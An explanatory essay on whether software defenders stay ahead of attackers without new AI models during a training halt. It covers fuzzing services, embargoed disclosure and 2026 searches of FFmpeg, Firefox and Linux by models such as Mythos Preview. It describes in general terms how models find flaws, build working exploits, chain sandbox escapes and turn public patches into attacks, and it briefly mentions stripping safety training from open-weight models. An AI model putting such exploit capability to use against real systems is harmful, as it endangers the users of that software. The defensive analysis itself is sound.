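# Source code, crash telemetry and embargoed disclosure: do they keep software defenders ahead without new AI models?

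## What defenders have that attackers lack, and why it matters for a training halt

Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, which an outsider can use to crash the program, read data it should protect or take over the machine it runs on. Defenders, the people who write software and the organisations that run it, try to find and repair these flaws before attackers find and use them. Both sides search with much the same tools, and AI models are now among the strongest, but the company that makes a program has more information to work with. It holds the source code (the text that programmers write and edit) and the build system that turns this text into a working product. It may also receive failure reports from customers' machines and private warnings from researchers. An attacker usually has only the finished program and whatever its maker publishes.

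This difference matters for the debate over a training halt, a proposal to stop training new frontier AI models while keeping existing ones in use. One objection is that a halt would mainly hurt defenders, because they need better models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. The strength of that objection depends on how much defenders could do with what they already have.

### The life of one flaw

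*Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the handling of a flaw into phases that run from discovery to deployment. A real flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that most major services handling video use to decode it, illustrates these phases.

**Introduction.** *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the FFmpeg flaw to 2003, when developers made a small bookkeeping mistake while adding support for a popular video format. A 2010 rewrite of the surrounding code turned the mistake into a vulnerability. At this stage neither defenders nor attackers know about the flaw, but the maker of a closed product can examine its code before anyone outside has access to the product. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the usual tools: static analysers, which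 look for suspicious patterns in code, and fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. FFmpeg's developers, however, work in public, so an attacker could read the faulty change as soon as the developers could.

Developers and academics fuzzed FFmpeg for years without finding this flaw. It was found by Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that the company gave first to selected defenders because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. The model had white-box access, meaning it could read the source code and also build, instrument and change the program. Carlini and colleagues placed a copy of each project in an isolated environment, where the model read the code, looked for possible weaknesses and ran the program to test them, adding debugging code when useful. A sanitizer, a check compiled into a program that reports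 memory errors as they happen, then separated real errors from false alarms. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also found several other important flaws.

Anyone can set up that search on FFmpeg. Against a closed product, an attacker starts from a stripped binary, a compiled program shipped without source code or the names that would explain its parts. It is unclear how much of a handicap this still is. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned that results from tests with source code do not reliably carry over to settings without it. Two months later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from stripped binaries, and that they had used this to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. They gave no success rate to compare with the open-source work. The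 same day, the security writer Bruce Schneier published *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* on his site, Schneier on Security. He listed the size of this handicap first among the unknowns and predicted that models will soon manage without source code.

If an attacker finds the flaw first, it is a zero-day, meaning that those who could fix it either don't know about it or haven't yet patched it. The vendor may still notice through crash telemetry, the failure reports that users' machines send automatically, because an attack that misfires can crash its target. But the vendor can have records of an attack without recognising it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites a 2012 study in which Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş looked back through a security vendor's records from 11 million machines. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before public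 disclosure, for 312 days on average and in one case for 30 months. Those records were not crash reports, but attacks are difficult to recognise in both.

**Private report.** A well-meaning person who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to those who can fix it before publishing the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Everyone involved often then agrees to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret for a set period while the vendor prepares a fix. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers to set up a channel for reports, a private place to develop patches and a list of parties who may be told early. Anthropic pays contractors to check its model's findings before reporting them, and commits to publishing the details no later than 135 days after the report.

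During an embargo, the vendor has an exact description of the flaw that attackers, in principle, lack. Secrecy can fail through a leak or through rediscovery, when someone else finds the flaw independently. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists both early publication and a second report of an embargoed flaw among the problems a vendor should prepare for. Nobody outside the vendors can say how long this lead usually lasts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined public records for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and did not find the date on which the vendor first received a report for any of them.

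A vendor can fix or change its product for every user, which an attacker cannot do. CSET warns against repairs that block one route to a flaw but leave its cause in place. A sound repair must also not slow the program down or break something else. With its build system, the vendor can produce the corrected program and test it before release. Schneier expects patching to be harder for AI models that work outside the development process, much as searching for flaws is harder for them without source code.

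**Release.** Once a flaw is disclosed or patched, attackers can learn most of what the vendor knew about it. The flaw is then called an n-day, and it remains open on machines without the update. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", and they measured how quickly a model can use it. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and produced working attacks for more than half of those. One of the harder ones took less than a day and cost under $2,000, where a skilled researcher would historically have needed days or weeks. In the 2012 study, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times once a flaw became public.

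The vendor can publish a fix and sometimes push it out automatically, but many customers decide when to install it. Large organisations test updates first in case they break their systems, and some internet-connected devices cannot be updated at all. FFmpeg fixes take even longer to reach users because each product that contains the library needs its own new release. Once a fix is public, attackers can target machines that haven't been updated without needing the vendor's private knowledge.

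### Three kinds of defender

Closed-source vendors such as Microsoft can have exclusive access to everything described above. They are exposed partly through the many open-source libraries in commercial products, because anyone can inspect that code.

Open-source maintainers have white-box access too, but so does everyone else, and Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on open-source code for that reason. Maintainers have a narrower advantage, consisting of private reports, the authority to accept changes into the official version and, in some projects, crash telemetry. It is also harder for them to keep a reported flaw secret, because a repair developed in the open can reveal the flaw before users have a release to install.

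The third group only runs software. A hospital or a water company typically cannot read or repair the code of the products it buys, and it often learns of a flaw when the public does. It can install updates quickly, limit what an intruder could reach and watch its own network. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* therefore asks the US government to help municipal water systems and electric utilities with tools, money and technical expertise. Some organizations belong to more than one group (a cloud provider both writes and runs software), but an argument about what "defenders" would lose in a halt may still hold for Microsoft and not for a water company.

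### The claim and the reply

Set out in steps, the objection to a halt runs as follows:

1. New models find flaws that older tools miss.
2. In the long run, defenders gain more from those models than attackers do.
3. So a training halt costs defenders most.

Carlini and colleagues argue carefully for the first two steps. Their argument covers how to release a powerful model and how defenders should respond, so it doesn't extend to the third.

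The evidence for the first step is the FFmpeg flaw and a broader comparison. Anthropic ran three Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from 1 (least severe) to 5. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases, grade 2 about 100 times and grade 3 once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2 and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details that would let others check. The comparison only partly answers that objection, because it tests Mythos Preview against Anthropic's own earlier models and grades the severity of crashes rather than counting distinct flaws.

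The second step relies on the precedent of fuzzers. When developers first ran them at large scale, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws, and Carlini and colleagues say that attackers did. Yet fuzzers became a standard part of defence, and public projects now use them to protect widely used open-source code. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of language models once security reaches a new equilibrium, in which defenders fix flaws before new code ships. They warn that attackers could benefit first if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that other tools that alarmed people, including the attack toolkit Metasploit, also ended up helping defenders.

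The precedent may not carry over. Fuzzers were cheap to run, but *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, notes that the strongest AI capabilities increasingly need a lot of computing power. Defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they must protect, while an attacker can spend on just one part. Bengio and colleagues, writing before Mythos Preview, left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, and thought it would depend partly on who gets access to which models.

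The precedent also fits the explanation that fuzzers served maintainers well largely because maintainers had access to the code and control over it. They could compile sanitizers into their own programs, test each change and then fix the bugs they found. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain after a new equilibrium is reached, but they also expect models to keep improving. If each stronger model upsets the balance again, continued training could keep postponing that equilibrium, and a halt might bring it closer.

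That leads to the reply, which has its own steps:

1. The advantages are real: with equal tools, whoever holds source code, crash telemetry and early private notice finds and repairs flaws sooner.
2. They do not depend on newer models, because existing tools (fuzzers, sanitizers, static analysers and AI models already trained) are enough to exploit them.
3. They last, despite theft, leaks, rediscovery and attackers' growing skill with stripped binaries.

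If all three hold, defenders stay ahead during a halt. Carlini and colleagues themselves provide some of the best support for the second. They found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked" with the older Opus 4.6, and estimated that organisations new to such tools could find many hundreds of flaws with models already on general release. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) notes that defenders control the software under attack and can vet it before release, which is central to the reply, but concludes that they should also have the best models available.

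### The baseline and the cases

A fair test has to assume that the halt binds every developer in every country, and that attackers and defenders both keep the models already trained. The first assumption is a big one. When AI chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China called the idea a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Neither the model shutdown of June 2026 nor the August pause in some of OpenAI's training runs (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*) applied that widely.

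The second supposition leaves attackers well equipped. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites a UK AI Security Institute assessment that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the frontier in June 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, did better on cyber tests but still fell well short of the leading models. A halt that bound everyone would prevent new training from closing that gap, but people could still get more out of existing models by improving the supporting software or, with open weights, by removing safety training.

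Eight cases bear on the two arguments:

| Case | Step it tests | What would count against that step |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, two public fuzzing services | Reply: no dependence on newer models | Older tools stop finding serious flaws |
| Firefox, which its developers searched again with stronger models, including Mythos Preview | Claim: new models find what older tools miss | Older tools, used fully, find the same flaws |
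| Windows and other closed software | Reply: source code is a real advantage | Attackers do nearly as well with stripped binaries |
| Windows Error Reporting | Reply: crash telemetry is a real advantage | Reports arrive, but nobody recognises the attack |
| Linux embargoes in 2026 | Reply: private notice lasts | Leaks or rediscovery end embargoes early |
| F5 and Microsoft's partner programme | Reply: exclusive knowledge lasts | Attackers obtain it from the vendor or its partners |
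| The 2026 repair backlog | Claim: defenders gain more in the long run | Defenders cannot repair flaws as fast as models find them |
| Two interruptions to frontier AI in 2026 | Claim: a halt costs defenders most | Defenders carry on with little loss |

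## OSS-Fuzz and syzbot: what testing with source code finds without new AI

Google runs two free services that continuously test open-source software. OSS-Fuzz, launched in 2016, covers libraries and applications, while syzbot covers operating-system kernels, mainly Linux. Both rely mostly on fuzzers, which don't need an AI model, so their results show what defenders can find with older tools and access to source code.

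### How a fuzzer uses source code

A fuzzer that generates random data rarely reaches code deep in a program. A video player, for example, rejects almost all such data at its first check, before the code behind that check runs. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL++ and libFuzzer reach more code because they record which parts of the program each input reaches.

That record comes from instrumentation. When developers build a program for fuzzing, the compiler inserts a marker at each branch, where the program can take one path or another. The fuzzer changes a sample file at random and runs the program on the result. If the new file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Otherwise it usually discards the file. After millions of rounds, it has a collection of files that pass the early checks and exercise code deep inside the program, even though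 nobody has specified what a valid file looks like.

Running faulty code often doesn't reveal the fault. A program that reads slightly past the end of a block of memory, for example, may keep running normally. Developers therefore compile in sanitizers to detect such errors.

Someone also has to write test entry points (also called harnesses or fuzz targets), short pieces of code that pass the fuzzer's data to a chosen function. A good entry point skips menus and network connections and can run the function more than a thousand times a second. However long it runs, the fuzzer can't test code that no entry point reaches.

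Each of these steps is easier with source code and a working build. The compiler can add markers and sanitizers, and an entry point can call internal functions that the finished product doesn't expose. An outsider can also fuzz a stripped binary, but with less information about which code each input reached and what it damaged.

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) describes how OSS-Fuzz automates fuzzing. Maintainers supply build instructions and entry points. OSS-Fuzz regularly fetches the latest code, builds it and passes it to ClusterFuzz, which spreads the fuzzing over many machines. When an input causes a crash, OSS-Fuzz files a report that includes the type of error and the range of code changes in which it first appeared. A companion tool, CIFuzz, can test every change, typically for about ten minutes, so developers can correct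 a mistake before they release it.

syzbot does similar work for kernels. Its fuzzer, syzkaller, generates sequences of the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel. In 2025 the syzbot team added a service that watches the Linux mailing lists for proposed patches, fuzzes them and replies with the results, ideally before a maintainer accepts the change.

### What the two services have found

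OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to the latest total on Google's project page. In the conference presentation *Syzbot BoF*, Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025) write that syzbot has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017.

The syzbot figure counts reports rather than repairs and doesn't separate security flaws from other bugs. Many of the bugs may be of little use to an attacker. In a July 2026 mailing-list thread, *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, the kernel maintainer Theodore Tso (2026) wrote that the syzbot bugs he sees require things like administrator rights or a deliberately corrupted file system. An attacker with administrator rights already controls most of the machine.

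To find out whether fuzzing eventually stops finding bugs, Shirai and colleagues examined about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects, and the second did in 20%. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed near a median of 2.19% for thousands of sessions. At that rate, a project with one session a day would have about eight sessions a year that find a new bug.

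The rate stays above zero partly because the code keeps changing. An earlier study that Shirai and colleagues cite found that 77% of OSS-Fuzz bugs came from recent changes. Programmers and the coding models they already use could keep writing new code during a training halt, so fuzzers would still have new mistakes to find even if they never improved.

They would need upkeep, though. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the code grew steadily while the number of lines the fuzzers reached hardly changed, so they tested a shrinking share of it. New code needs new entry points, and Google began using AI models to write them in 2023. By November 2024, entry points written by these models, which are now at least two years old, had uncovered 26 flaws, according to The Hacker News (2024). One flaw, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google said no existing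 human-written entry point could have exposed it.

People can also find more bugs by auditing and repairing the entry points they already have. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, a progress report from spring 2026, lists 62 reported vulnerabilities in 26 projects, most of them from audits of OSS-Fuzz entry points. Repairing broken entry points exposed another OpenSSL flaw, this one 25 years old and of low severity.

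Static analysers such as CodeQL cover some of the code that fuzzers never run, and they need neither an entry point nor a crash. CodeQL can flag a path by which text from a stranger's web request reaches a database command without a safety check. But some of these tools' warnings are false. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites studies that put the share anywhere from a few percent to over 40%, and a survey in which only about 20% of developers actively used such tools. CSET adds that both fuzzers and static analysers take considerable expertise to set up and interpret.

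Existing AI models can take over some of that work. Korda and Evron's system first uses ordinary program analysis to discard code that outsiders can't reach, which left 390 of OpenSSL's 15,232 functions. Claude Sonnet 4 then narrowed these to 49, and Claude Opus 4 searched those for flaws. On a set of projects that also included WordPress, the system found previously unreported vulnerabilities using models several generations behind the current ones.

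### Why each new flaw costs more

Fuzzers find fewer and fewer flaws in code that stays the same. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two standard fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They calculated that doubling the number of machines would halve the time needed to find the same flaws, but that finding each additional flaw in the same time would require multiplying the number of machines.

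Their explanation starts from how rarely random inputs trigger a given flaw. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that one input triggers flaw *i*. The chance that *n* inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of flaws found is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

If a few flaws are easy to trigger and a great many are very hard, this sum rises quickly at first and then slowly. Take an invented program with five flaws, each ten times harder to trigger than the one before:

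| Flaw | Average inputs needed | Chance of discovery with 1 billion inputs | With 10 billion | With 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| B | 1 billion | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| C | 10 billion | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| D | 100 billion | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| E | 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Expected number found** | | **1.7** | **2.7** | **3.7** |

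The first billion inputs expose 1.7 flaws on average. Finding one more flaw takes another nine billion inputs, and finding the next takes another 90 billion. Defenders who keep running the same fuzzer on the same code therefore find fewer and fewer new flaws per input.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker who starts after the defenders will find fewer flaws. Suppose the defenders run a billion inputs and fix everything they find. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a billion inputs can expect to find about 0.3 new flaws, compared with 1.7 for whoever searched first. With ten billion inputs, the attacker would find about one. In a larger illustration from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, then uses 2.5 million for a month and finds five critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more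 in a month.

This helps defenders only up to a point, because an attacker needs just one usable flaw. At 0.3 flaws per program, a search of a thousand programs would still find about 300. Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, since anyone else can easily rediscover a known flaw that hasn't been fixed.

The result also depends on both sides using the same fuzzer. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose comments Böhme and Falk collected, pointed out that a flaw's difficulty isn't fixed, because a better way of generating inputs can reduce the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. A new tool might make flaw E in the table as easy to find as flaw A. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from simple mathematical models, in which a more creative method finds more vulnerabilities in the long run than one that is only faster.

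Finding the next flaw could take fewer machines than Böhme and Falk estimated, for both attackers and defenders. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that when fuzzers are well coordinated, their speed can increase by a larger factor than the number of machines.

A halt to new frontier models would therefore preserve the defenders' head start only against attackers who use similar methods. It would remove those models as a source of better methods, but not other sources, such as better-designed fuzzers.

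### What fuzzers miss

A different method found the FFmpeg flaw described earlier. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it, according to Anthropic's account in PiunikaWeb (2026). The flaw appears only when a single video frame consists of tens of thousands of pieces, while real video uses a handful. A file with a few hundred pieces runs much the same code as one with tens of thousands, so coverage barely indicates whether the fuzzer is getting closer. Someone who reads the source can see that a counter might grow until it matches a value the program reserves for another purpose.

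Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack. Mythos Preview found a more serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. That flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years and let a stranger take complete control of certain file servers over the internet.

Other models may not be able to replace Mythos Preview in this kind of search. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, describes giving several models a whole file containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found. None identified it correctly. Models can reliably find the flaw if someone first describes how it works, but a defender looking for unknown flaws has no such description.

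The effect of a halt in training depends on when it starts. If training had stopped before Mythos Preview, defenders would probably have taken longer to find these flaws. If it stopped now, they would still have Mythos Preview and its existing successors, and would lose only what future models could find beyond that. The size of that loss can't be estimated from flaws that an existing model has already found.

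Fuzzers have a harder time finding logic flaws, in which a program does something its designers meant to forbid, such as letting a user in without the right password. These flaws involve no memory error, so the program doesn't crash and sanitizers report no error. Static analysers catch some of them, but Korda and Evron note that data-flow searches like theirs are poorly suited to finding missing limits, violations of a protocol's rules and mistakes that arise only when several components interact.

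Mythos Preview found many such flaws, including ways to bypass a login and gain administrator rights. It also found a critical flaw in a widely used cryptography library that let an outsider bypass certificate checks. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that these flaws are harder to verify than memory errors, because no sanitizer can confirm them automatically.

Developers can sometimes help a fuzzer find a logic flaw by adding a check that fails when the program breaks a particular rule. Google extended OSS-Fuzz in 2021 to catch flaws like Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in a Java logging library, and in 2022 to catch more kinds of flaws other than memory errors. This only works for rules that someone has thought to write down. For the rest, defenders depend on human reviewers and on AI models that can work out what the code is supposed to do, so the argument that defenders can stay ahead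 without new models relies heavily here on the quality of existing ones.

### What attackers can use too

Anyone can download the fuzzers, the open-source code and the OSS-Fuzz entry points, and run them privately. Daily coverage reports also show which parts of a project the fuzzers have not reached, which helps both maintainers planning new tests and attackers looking for neglected code. But OSS-Fuzz gives maintainers a head start on the bugs it finds, because it keeps each report private for 90 days or until they fix the bug.

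syzbot gives them no such lead. As Google's *syzbot* documentation explains, the service sends its reports automatically to public kernel mailing lists, where attackers can read them at the same time as the developers. A 2019 study cited by Shirai and colleagues put the median time to fix a syzbot bug in Linux at 38 days. Some take much longer. Biggers (2022), in *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?*, counted 888 open reports for the main Linux kernel, of which 577 were more than a year old, although he noted that developers had often already fixed the bugs behind the old ones.

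There is little public evidence of how much attackers use these reports. In March 2026 hailfinger (2026), a reader commenting under the title *Significant raise of reports* on the Linux news site LWN, guessed that someone would soon use the backlog in an attack and might already be doing so. Carlini and colleagues have shown that a syzbot-style finding can be more useful to an attacker than its label suggests. In November 2024 syzkaller reported a Linux flaw as an improper read of memory, but the flaw also allowed improper writes. Mythos Preview later used it to build an exploit that gained full control of a test machine. Developers had patched the flaw long before, so the experiment put no up-to-date system at risk.

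### What only maintainers can do

If a test exposes a mistake in a proposed change, maintainers can correct or reject the change before anyone installs it. An attacker can run the same test on the public patch, but can't use the flaw against users if it never ships. Since 77% of OSS-Fuzz bugs came from recent changes, maintainers could stop a large share of the bugs fuzzers find before they reach users, though the figure doesn't separate bugs caught before a release from those caught soon after.

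Short tests will miss bugs that are harder to find. In the same July 2026 thread, Potapenko (2026), a syzbot developer, described testing a patch on eight machines for three hours, or one machine-day, without finding anything new. Another developer replied that this was far too little, citing a bug that syzbot had needed more than a month to expose. Potapenko estimated that finding that bug took 420 machine-days. Borrowing 20 more machines would have cut the wait to about 12.5 days, but would have stopped syzbot's tests of the main networking code in the meantime. More computers would ease this shortage without any new AI model.

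Maintainers can also change the official code, to repair a flaw or to make the program easier to test. For instance, the syzbot team is working on a framework that lets a fuzzer call internal kernel functions directly. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached proposed repairs to some of its reports for C and C++ programs. CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, writes the repairs, and Google engineers currently review each one before a maintainer sees it. Kilian and Ingram (2026) write in *From Finding to Fixing* that Google still starts from fuzzing because it produces almost no false alarms, and because continuously scanning large projects with frontier models would cost more than most of those projects can afford.

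Google lets closed-source vendors run their own copies of ClusterFuzz, so they can test every change without publishing their source code, entry points or list of unfixed crashes.

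## Firefox: the same source code searched with stronger models

During 2026, engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, searched largely the same Firefox source code with successively stronger AI models. This makes Firefox closer to an experiment on how much a stronger model adds. Fuzzing records from hundreds of projects can't show this, because every project differs in its code, maintainers and history of testing. Firefox is also a hard target. Hundreds of millions of people use it, and Mozilla's security team attacks it every day with fuzzers and by hand.

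Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The monthly number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April, more than in all of 2025. Stephanie Domas, Mozilla's vice-president of security, described the change as "Same team. Same codebase. Completely different leverage" in a statement quoted in Stiennon's *More Mythos and Mozilla*. The team and code stayed much the same, but the models were not the only change.

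### Two searches of one browser

Anthropic ran the first search, described in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The team wanted a harder test after an earlier model solved nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws. They first asked Opus 4.6 to find old Firefox flaws again. It found a high percentage, but some may have been in its training data, so the team had it search the current code instead. Within 20 minutes it reported a serious memory error in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Three researchers confirmed the error. By the time they had filed a report, the model had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the program.

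Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk. Over two weeks, the search covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 described real errors, and credit this to checking each one with a sanitizer. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from this search, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 22 of them were security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

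Mozilla ran the second search itself. Its engineers had already tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, but these only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful. After the February reports, the engineers built a system that lets a model write and run test cases, then discard any suspected flaw it can't reproduce. The system runs on Mozilla's fuzzing infrastructure across many machines, with each job searching one file. The engineers also added steps to remove duplicates, rank the reports and track each fix through to release. They began with Opus 4.6, which found what they call an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws, and switched to Mythos Preview when Anthropic gave them early access. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified.

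| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Where they looked | The JavaScript engine, then other parts of the browser | Files and functions chosen by staff and by automated signals |
| What they counted | Security flaws among 112 reports | Security flaws fixed in Firefox 150 |
| Total | 22 | 271 |
| High severity | 14 | 180 |

Mozilla published twelve examples of its recent finds but did not say which model found each. One flaw was 20 years old. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, was much like the FFmpeg flaw. It occurred when a web page pushed a number past the limit of the space reserved for it. Several could help an attacker escape the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs each website.

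White-box access is especially useful for finding sandbox escapes, very few of which are found by fuzzers. Mozilla lets the model rewrite the sandboxed code to behave as if an attacker had already taken it over, then look for a way out. Attackers can set up the same search because Firefox is open source, but Mozilla can fix the flaws it finds before attackers find them.

### How much of the increase came from the model

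Mozilla attributes the jump both to better models and to better methods for steering them and filtering their results. flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?* fairly objects that Mozilla still credits the 271 flaws to Mythos Preview, without saying how many Opus 4.6 would have found in the same system. The two searches also differed in who ran them and where they looked, and neither company's account gives the cost of its search. The monthly totals also depend on staff, because they count repairs, and more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

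Mozilla's breakdown of the 423 April fixes allows a rough comparison between models. Outside researchers reported 41 of the bugs. Mythos Preview found the 271 fixed in Firefox 150 and about 37 that Mozilla fixed in other releases. Other models in the same system found about 37, and fuzzing and other techniques found about 37 more. Mythos Preview therefore found around eight times as many bugs as the other models combined. But Mozilla doesn't report how it divided machine time among the models, and it may have given most of it to Mythos Preview, the newest.

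Mythos Preview probably looked less impressive than it was because it searched after Opus 4.6. By the time it started, Anthropic and Mozilla had found and begun fixing many of the flaws that Opus 4.6 could detect. The 271 flaws it found therefore exclude many that both models would have caught.

Mozilla could still run a better test by using Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's current system to search the public source code of Firefox 149, with as much computing time as Mythos Preview had, and counting how many of the 271 flaws it finds. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 before Mozilla fixed those flaws, so the model can't have learned about them from the fixes. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much of the difference Opus 4.6 could have made up with a better system and more effort.

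### Did Mythos Preview find 271 flaws or three?

On the day Mozilla announced the 271 flaws, it published its official list of security fixes in Firefox 150. Entries in such lists have CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* points out that only three of the 41 entries credited Anthropic's Claude models. By contrast, it counts 22 entries crediting Anthropic in the February advisory for Firefox 148 (Mozilla, 2026), the same number Mozilla had announced.

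This is because Mozilla lists its own discoveries differently from those of outsiders. In February, Anthropic was an outside reporter, so each of its flaws got an entry with a credit. In April, Mozilla's staff ran the model themselves. Mozilla grouped the memory errors they found under three entries, which the Firefox 150 advisory from Mozilla (2026) credits to its engineers and its fuzzing team. Mozilla later revealed that these entries contain 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is enough to include the 271 from Mythos Preview and 45 from other methods.

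The three entries that credit Claude are for bugs that Anthropic had reported separately, a couple of months earlier. These are different flaws from the 271, so the count of three is not evidence against the larger figure. In *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing*, a June assessment published by flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer (2026) still wrote that the 271 come to "roughly three" in the official record.

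The advisory shows that Mozilla's staff found enough bugs to account for the 271, but its collective entries don't record which tool found each one, so that number still depends on Mozilla's word. flyingpenguin also has a point about the word "vulnerability". Mozilla rates a memory error as high severity if it produces certain symptoms in a sanitizer and a website could trigger it during normal browsing, generally without checking whether an attacker could exploit the error. In the advisory, Mozilla says only that it presumes some of the grouped bugs could have let an attacker run code, given enough effort.

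Later totals are hard to compare with these because Mozilla now gives each memory error its staff find a separate entry, which raises the count even if the number of bugs stays the same (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to do harm, such as running the attacker's own code. Anthropic tested exploit writing separately by asking Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Mythos Preview later produced 181 working exploits.

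*claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) reports that the second test had 250 attempts, five on each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded 72% of the time, and it partly succeeded in another 29 attempts. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at most 1% of its attempts. Anthropic ran those under less controlled conditions, so the comparison isn't exact, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

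Both tests left out some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox. An attacker would usually have to combine several exploits against the full browser. Carlini and colleagues describe one case in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws in an unnamed browser to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

Other tests show the same gap between the two skills. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 41 patched flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Every model could trigger the flaws it was given. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any under the same conditions. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

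Defenders mainly need to find flaws. Mozilla's engineers assume that a serious memory error could be exploited and fix it, because building an exploit would take time away from finding and fixing others. Exploits can still help defenders decide what to fix first, which matters most to maintainers who have more reports than they can handle. The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found looked harmless at first, since the operating system normally blocks that type of attack. Anthropic's researchers would not have realised that the protection didn't cover this code if the model hadn't built a working exploit.

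Attackers need exploits, but they have less need to search for flaws because published patches point to them. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and concluded that this "gives defenders the advantage". They doubted that the advantage would last, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later.

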